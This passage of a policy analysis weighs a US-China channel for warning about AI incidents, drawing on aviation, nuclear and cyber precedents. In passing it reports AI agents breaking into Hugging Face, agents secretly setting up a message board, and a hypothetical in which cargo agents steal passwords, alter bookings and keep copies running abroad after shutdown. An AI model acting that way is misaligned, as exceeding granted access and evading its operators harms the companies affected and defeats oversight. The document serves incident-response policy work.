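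Nobody has said publicly who will staff the line. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A line needs someone authorized to answer it, which is harder to arrange than the equipment. The September summit complicated matters by putting military communications on a separate track. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The near miss with the Chinese ship involved both an AI error and a military operation, so officials would have had to decide which line to use while planes were in the air.

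Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary channel, proposed answers to some of these questions in early October. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US-China AI dialogue in November discuss?"), which the financial news site 华尔街见闻 republished, suggests three lines of work:

1. Agree on categories and grades of risk, including which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control.
2. Settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not.
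3. Put AI within wider exchanges in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

The second proposal is the most useful because it covers most of what the governments left open. The writer also argues convincingly that without notices, nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks are changing. However, the article suggests no deadline, threshold or penalty. It quotes a person connected with the Chinese negotiating team as saying that time was very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. That would explain why the published agreement contains so little detail.

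The tone differs sharply from Yuyuan Tantian's attack on the "American disease" five weeks earlier. In August the channel had said substantive discussion could begin only after Washington investigated its companies and opened them to audits. The October article drops that condition and describes cooperation as more likely than a few months before. The writer had spoken to a former OpenAI engineer, participants in unofficial US-China talks, and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator. McNerney suggested that California could build trust and rules first while the federal government moved slowly. But the state cannot conduct foreign policy for Washington, and its incident reports are confidential.

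Abiri points out in a Caixin column that, even with better rules, a warning system helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices moves in that direction, but it does not oblige any developer to adopt them.

### Whether accusations wreck cooperation

The record of 2026 rules out the simplest version of this claim. Talks followed shortly after hostile American measures three times in seven months:

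- In April, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of AI. Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in May.
- On 8 September, three American agencies issued their advisory on copying. Negotiators met in New York 12 days later, and the two governments announced the channel within the week.
- On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met three days later.

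The April accusation was one of several sources of tension before the Beijing summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists it alongside sanctions on Chinese satellite firms and oil refineries, and charges against a California mayor accused of working for China. Prosecutors unsealed those charges 48 hours before Trump landed. Beijing rejected the September advisory as groundless but did not cancel the talks.

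Beijing has suspended talks with Washington over other disputes. It suspended the cyber working group in 2014 over charges against Chinese army officers, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The September advisory may have been easier to tolerate because it named companies instead of officials and announced no sanctions. China also had more to lose in 2026. By September the two governments were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and an extension of their trade truce, which gave Beijing a reason to keep talking even if it denounced the accusation in public.

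Even if accusations don't stop a meeting, they might make officials less willing to share the details of an incident, for fear that the details will appear in the next advisory. The September agreement does not oblige either side to share evidence. It also does not cover distillation, which George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok could come up at future meetings. The accusations could explain this narrow scope, but so could the fact that the two governments had only a few days to draft the text. We don't know what they would have agreed to without the advisory.

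The published text on the AI dialogue does not mention chip controls, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes that dispute as unresolved after Shenzhen. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and defended a technological lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models. On 24 November a Caixin headline reported that Washington had blacklisted several South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba. The governments could therefore agree to warn each other while leaving their largest technology dispute open. The chip dispute may not stay separate from the AI talks, since China used the Geneva talks to complain about American restrictions and could do so again.

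Signing the September agreement also didn't require either side to reveal a secret, change a law or restrain a company. An accusation is most likely to matter when cooperation means giving something up or taking a risk, for example when Washington has to tell Beijing about a dangerous flaw in an American model that Chinese hackers could exploit. Nothing published shows that either government has yet used the channel for a real incident.

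### Whether shared danger brings rivals together

Some people close to the subject attribute the agreement to shared danger. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the proposed mechanism did not require strategic trust first, because it started from vulnerabilities that both countries have. Bessent also said the dialogue should guard against shared risks. Between the inconclusive May summit and the September agreement, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the investigators published their findings, which gave officials a vivid example of what a warning might cover.

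But the order of events is weak evidence that the breach caused the agreement. Trump and Xi had discussed a dialogue two months before the breach, and neither government mentioned the breach in the sentences announcing the channel. Specialists also warned about loss of control throughout 2024 and 2025, yet the Geneva talks lapsed and nothing replaced them, which suggests that shared danger alone was not enough to keep the governments talking. The danger may have had to become concrete before they would reach an agreement, but the relationship between the two leaders was also changing.

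The agreement was part of a larger package that included trade, military communications and chemicals used to make fentanyl. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". On that reading, the two leaders wanted better relations, and AI was a convenient subject to agree on. Trump's statements also suggest that fear of AI was not the main reason for the agreement. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and at APEC he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

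Shared danger probably made the channel easier to justify, and easing trade tensions probably determined its timing. The next year may help separate these explanations. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed and officials still staffed the channel, that would be good evidence that both governments value the warnings themselves. If Beijing or Washington suspended the channel over tariffs or Taiwan, it would look more like a by-product of temporarily friendlier relations.

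### The institutes' network, CnAISDA and the UN

Several governments cooperate on AI testing without China. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare test methods and run joint exercises on models, which can find weaknesses before they cause harm. The network has no service for reporting or investigating incidents.

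China presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in Paris in February 2025. It links existing universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its founders meant it mainly to represent China in discussions abroad. American officials could use it to find Chinese experts for the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described. It would be a poor place to send an urgent warning, because it is not a regulator and Chinese companies have no duty to report incidents to it.

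In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, which includes both the United States and China, created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to exchange views. Both cover only non-military AI. The United States was one of two countries that voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The experts can write about incidents and governments can discuss them, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue takes urgent reports or can require a company to hand over its logs.

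Yuyuan Tantian's proposal to bring more countries into the talks therefore faces American resistance, but there is a practical case for it. OpenAI's agents also caused an intrusion in Germany, and a line connecting only Washington and Beijing would not warn the German government.

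## Ways to investigate and warn without first settling blame

Aviation and nuclear regulators have procedures for warning other countries about an accident and finding its causes while courts and governments argue over fault. The United States tried something similar for cyberattacks. These arrangements work reasonably well in ordinary cases but have failed when a government had a strong reason to withhold evidence or end an inquiry.

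### Air accidents and Korean Air Lines flight 007

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the rules for investigating air accidents in an annex to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Prosecutors may still bring charges and families may still sue, but in separate proceedings.

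The country where an aircraft accident happens normally leads the investigation. It must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, even if its information is incomplete. Each of them can appoint a representative, who may examine the wreckage, see the evidence and join discussions of the causes. They usually have 30 days to comment on the draft report, and if the investigators reject a country's technical objection, that country can insist that the objection be appended to the report. The investigating country may not release cockpit voice recordings or witness statements for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Pilots would tell investigators less if they expected their words to be used in court.

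On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin after the airliner strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Moscow first denied shooting the airliner down, then said it had been spying for the Americans. In an address on 5 September, Reagan (1983) called the attack a "massacre" and a "crime against humanity". Soviet divers salvaged the flight recorders within two months, according to ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions*, but Moscow kept this secret and ICAO had to write its first report without them. Reagan's language may have hardened the Soviet position, but it cannot explain the secrecy, because the denials began before his speech.

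The recorders came to light only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The South China Morning Post reported that Russian officials found them in 1992 with the help of a boastful memo, according to which the military had hidden them "where even our children won't be able to find them". When President Yeltsin handed over related documents, he said he regretted that his country "did not tell the truth", according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U.S.* ICAO's council decided in December 1992 to complete its investigation, and Russia delivered the tapes the next month. They showed that the crew had held a constant compass heading for more than five hours, apparently without noticing that they were off course, which largely discredited the theory that the plane had been spying.

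Investigators using Annex 13 could not force Moscow to hand over the tapes. Warnings were easier to arrange. In 1985, while Moscow was still hiding the recorders, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan agreed to link air traffic control centres around the North Pacific so controllers could tell one another about airliners in trouble.

The United States and China have worked together under Annex 13. After a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American specialists helped Chinese investigators read the voice recorder at a laboratory in Washington. Under Annex 13, a final report should be published within twelve months if possible, but three years after the crash China had still not published one. Sharing the most sensitive evidence did not ensure that the public learned what investigators had concluded from it.

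An AI version of Annex 13 would first have to specify which countries may take part in an investigation. The obvious candidates are the developer's country, the country of the company running the system and any country where it did harm. Companies would also have to keep logs in an agreed form, as airlines must carry flight recorders. For an open-weight model, whoever runs it would have to keep the logs, since the developer receives none. Annex 13 also requires investigators to be independent of the aviation authorities. CAISI would struggle to meet that standard because its parent department promotes American AI.

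### Confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and identifying details before it adds a report to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

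NASA's aviation safety reporting system was not designed to carry warnings between rival governments, but Chinese and American airlines can read its database equally easily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to anonymous and confidential reporting as a way to encourage people to report AI incidents. Anonymity is harder to protect in AI because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with many thousands of pilots. A report that 1,200 agents had set up a secret message board would identify the company even without its name. An AI equivalent of NASA's system could combine several cases before publishing them, but that would be too slow for an urgent warning. Confidential reporting is therefore better suited to near misses, particularly if the organisation receiving the reports neither regulates AI companies nor competes with them.

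### Nuclear accidents

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). A country that has an accident must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send them whatever it knows about the release, the weather and the "assumed or established cause". It may ask them to keep those details confidential. Every party must keep a contact point available at all times. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* reports 136 parties. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined during the Cold War.

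The duty applies only to accidents whose radiation crosses or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" to another country. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for that significance. Its list of covered activities does not include nuclear weapons, though governments may voluntarily report accidents that the duty does not cover. The treaty does not provide for inspections or penalties.

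In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. European scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has its Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no country sent a notice. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the ruthenium came from Mayak.

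The treaty has no severity scale, but the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), introduced in 1990, rates events from 1 to 7, with each step about ten times as severe as the last. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. An event that harms nobody can still reach level 3 if enough safety barriers fail, so the scale covers near misses. However, each country rates its own events, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the March 2011 Fukushima accident at 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 after a month. The increases reflected better information, but they also made the early statements look like a cover-up.

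An AI treaty could copy two features of the 1986 convention on nuclear accident notification: permanent contact points and a duty to share facts early, even if they are incomplete. A severity scale for AI incidents should mark first ratings as provisional, because Fukushima's first rating was later raised. Governments could not count on detecting foreign incidents themselves, as Sweden did with Chernobyl, because a failure inside an AI company may leave no trace abroad.

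### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work the next year. Its members, drawn from government agencies and private companies, reviewed major hacking cases and published the lessons. The board could not compel anyone to provide evidence. Chinese officials answered some of its questions for its first report, on the Log4j software flaw.

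The US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service is a good example of separating lessons from blame. The board accepted that hackers linked to China were responsible, but it focused on Microsoft's security failures and concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion. A report that only accused Beijing would have been much less useful to other companies.

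The board was more independent of Microsoft than of the government. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security, and a department official chaired it. In late 2024 it began reviewing intrusions into nine American telecoms companies by Salt Typhoon, a group backed by China, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this one, citing the "misuse of resources". The blog post *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), whose writer had served on or worked with two of the department's other committees, called the decision political and predicted that the new members would tell Trump what he wanted to hear. The order left the Salt Typhoon review without investigators, but because it covered every committee, it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to suppress that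 review. An AI board would need a basis in law, fixed terms for its members, its own budget and the power to demand logs.

### Current proposals for AI

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for deciding which AI incidents other countries should hear about. The scheme labels incidents "escalate" if they need international coordination, "alert" if sharing information would help, and "discard" if they need no international response. The theft of a model's weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control over its system all escalate even if no one has been harmed yet. When the researchers tried the scheme on ten incidents, five escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases involved military targeting, because the scheme follows existing legal exemptions. The American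 military's near boarding of a Chinese ship would probably be discarded too. The researchers chose the ten cases, so the trial doesn't show how many false alarms the scheme would produce in daily use.

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh recommend a voluntary channel for civilian agencies to share technical facts without attribution. It would cover malfunctions, misuse by criminals, theft by third parties and accidental harm across borders. Hostile acts clearly traced to a state would go through other channels. The two proposals therefore differ on state-sponsored hacking with AI, which Gomez and colleagues would escalate at once. Excluding such hacking seems right for a channel between Washington and Beijing, because neither government is likely to warn the other about its own spying.

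Elmgren and Koh also define incidents as events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face breach might not have met that definition. A high threshold keeps the line clear for emergencies but excludes near misses that both sides could learn from. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports of particular incidents. Washington and Beijing could likewise reserve the urgent line for emergencies and discuss near misses at regular meetings. Elmgren and Koh already want officials to use the line for routine exchanges, so that it works when they need it.

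The wording of a warning matters as much as the threshold. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). "Still under investigation" is the best default, since it is usually true in the first hours and commits neither government to a cause. The European Commission's draft form for serious AI incidents similarly asks companies for a likely cause at first and leaves the definitive one to the final report, as Sidhu and colleagues explain.

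For the later investigation, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest a standing body that would agree on definitions and review incidents. Their model is the regular talks between the American and Chinese armed forces about safety at sea. One weakness of that precedent is that Beijing cancelled the talks in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. Another proposal, a design memo called *Incident reporting*, would have developers from both countries review the reports. The developers have the expertise, but they would be reading their competitors' secrets. A laboratory in a third country, with one reviewer from each side, would be safer. Unlike METR and Redwood at OpenAI, it would need permission to assess the company's safeguards.

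Much of this work began in informal talks between experts. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the talks' survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". The experts can draft definitions that officials would hesitate to propose, but they cannot commit their governments. Neither government has publicly endorsed their latest proposals. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that officials start with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). The Hugging Face breach would be a good first exercise, because both sides can read the investigators' report in their own language and neither would have to reveal secrets.

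### Objections and replies

Intelligence agencies would study every message on such a line. A warning about a flaw could teach a rival how to exploit it and reveal what the sender can detect. The sender can reduce this risk by giving defensive instructions, such as which passwords to cancel, without explaining how the attack works. Some risk remains because a skilled reader can often infer the flaw from the defence. If no fix exists yet, a government may reasonably delay sharing the details, but the other country stays exposed in the meantime.

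A government might also use the line to lie, by launching an attack and reporting it as an accident, and no wording can prevent this. But the recipient can cancel the stolen passwords without accepting the explanation, and can still investigate and accuse the sender later. The danger is greater if the recipient holds back its own defences because it believes the message, so a warning should never require the recipient to refrain from anything.

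Frequent false alarms could lead officials to ignore a real one. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, whose staff already check large numbers of automated alerts. Clear forms help officials recognise real events. In June 2008, Slovenia reported a leak at its Krško nuclear plant on a form marked as an exercise, then had to explain to its neighbours that the event was real. No radiation escaped. Regular drills would expose such mistakes. Governments would also have less reason to wait for certainty if they could withdraw a warning without penalty.

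Aviation rules protect what a pilot tells investigators, but not the airline's maintenance records, which a court can demand from the airline itself. An AI scheme could likewise protect interviews and draft findings while leaving the original logs open to courts and regulators. Victims may object that an inquiry that assigns no blame helps careless companies avoid responsibility. That objection is fair against a scheme that promises immunity to everyone who reports, but weaker against one with these narrower protections.

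The most serious doubt is whether anyone would answer. Chinese officials declined American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Elmgren and Koh report that a call on the existing defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice. The remedy is for leaders to approve a standard form in advance, so that a duty officer can send it without a new political decision. That might work for an incident involving a cargo system, but it is much less likely to work for anything that embarrasses the armed forces.

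Even a well-run line would miss some cases. According to *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them.

### A hypothetical warning

Suppose a Chinese shipping company uses AI agents to schedule cargo. Its security staff discover that the agents have obtained passwords for port software in four countries, including the United States, and are moving other companies' bookings to free up berths. The staff stop the agents they can find, but copies are still running on rented servers abroad.

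The company reports to its provincial regulator by 06:00, within China's four-hour limit, and the national regulator has the case by 07:00. Officials there check it against the agreed levels. The company has lost control of the agents and they are affecting systems in other countries, so the case requires an urgent warning. At 08:00 the duty officer sends Washington this form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
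| Type of message | Real event, not an exercise |
| What is happening | AI agents are changing cargo bookings with stolen passwords |
| First noticed | Monday, 02:00 Beijing time |
| Status | Unauthorised; cause under investigation |
| Provisional severity | Urgent |
| Where | Port software in four countries, possibly more |
| What to do | Cancel the listed passwords; block the listed servers |
| Not yet known | Number of copies still running |
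| Next update | 14:00 |

The form does not include the company's name, the model's name or an apology. The American duty officer acknowledges it, passes the lists to port operators and asks whether the agents have changed any records of dangerous goods. By noon the ports have cancelled the passwords and found 60 altered bookings. The 14:00 update contains the answer to the officer's question and a corrected count of five countries.

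The exchange could fail if officials in Beijing held the form while they waited for senior approval, since the ports would have discovered the problem themselves by Wednesday. It could also fail if somebody in Washington leaked the form as proof that Chinese AI is dangerous, which would give Beijing a reason to send less next time.

Meanwhile the company copies its logs, calculates a hash (a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files), and deposits the hash with a laboratory in Singapore. Reviewers can use the hash to detect later tampering, but it cannot prove that the logs were complete when the company copied them, so they also compare the logs with the ports' own records.

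After 30 days, reviewers from China, the United States and Singapore publish a preliminary account. They find that the company had given the agents more access than the job needed and had ignored a similar failure in a test a month earlier. Developers elsewhere can check their own systems for the same mistake. The Chinese regulator opens a separate case against the company, and two ports sue for their losses, using logs they obtain through the courts. The American reviewer suspects that a manager knew what the agents were doing and let them continue. The other two find the evidence too weak, so the final report includes her objection as an appendix, with the log entries she relies on.
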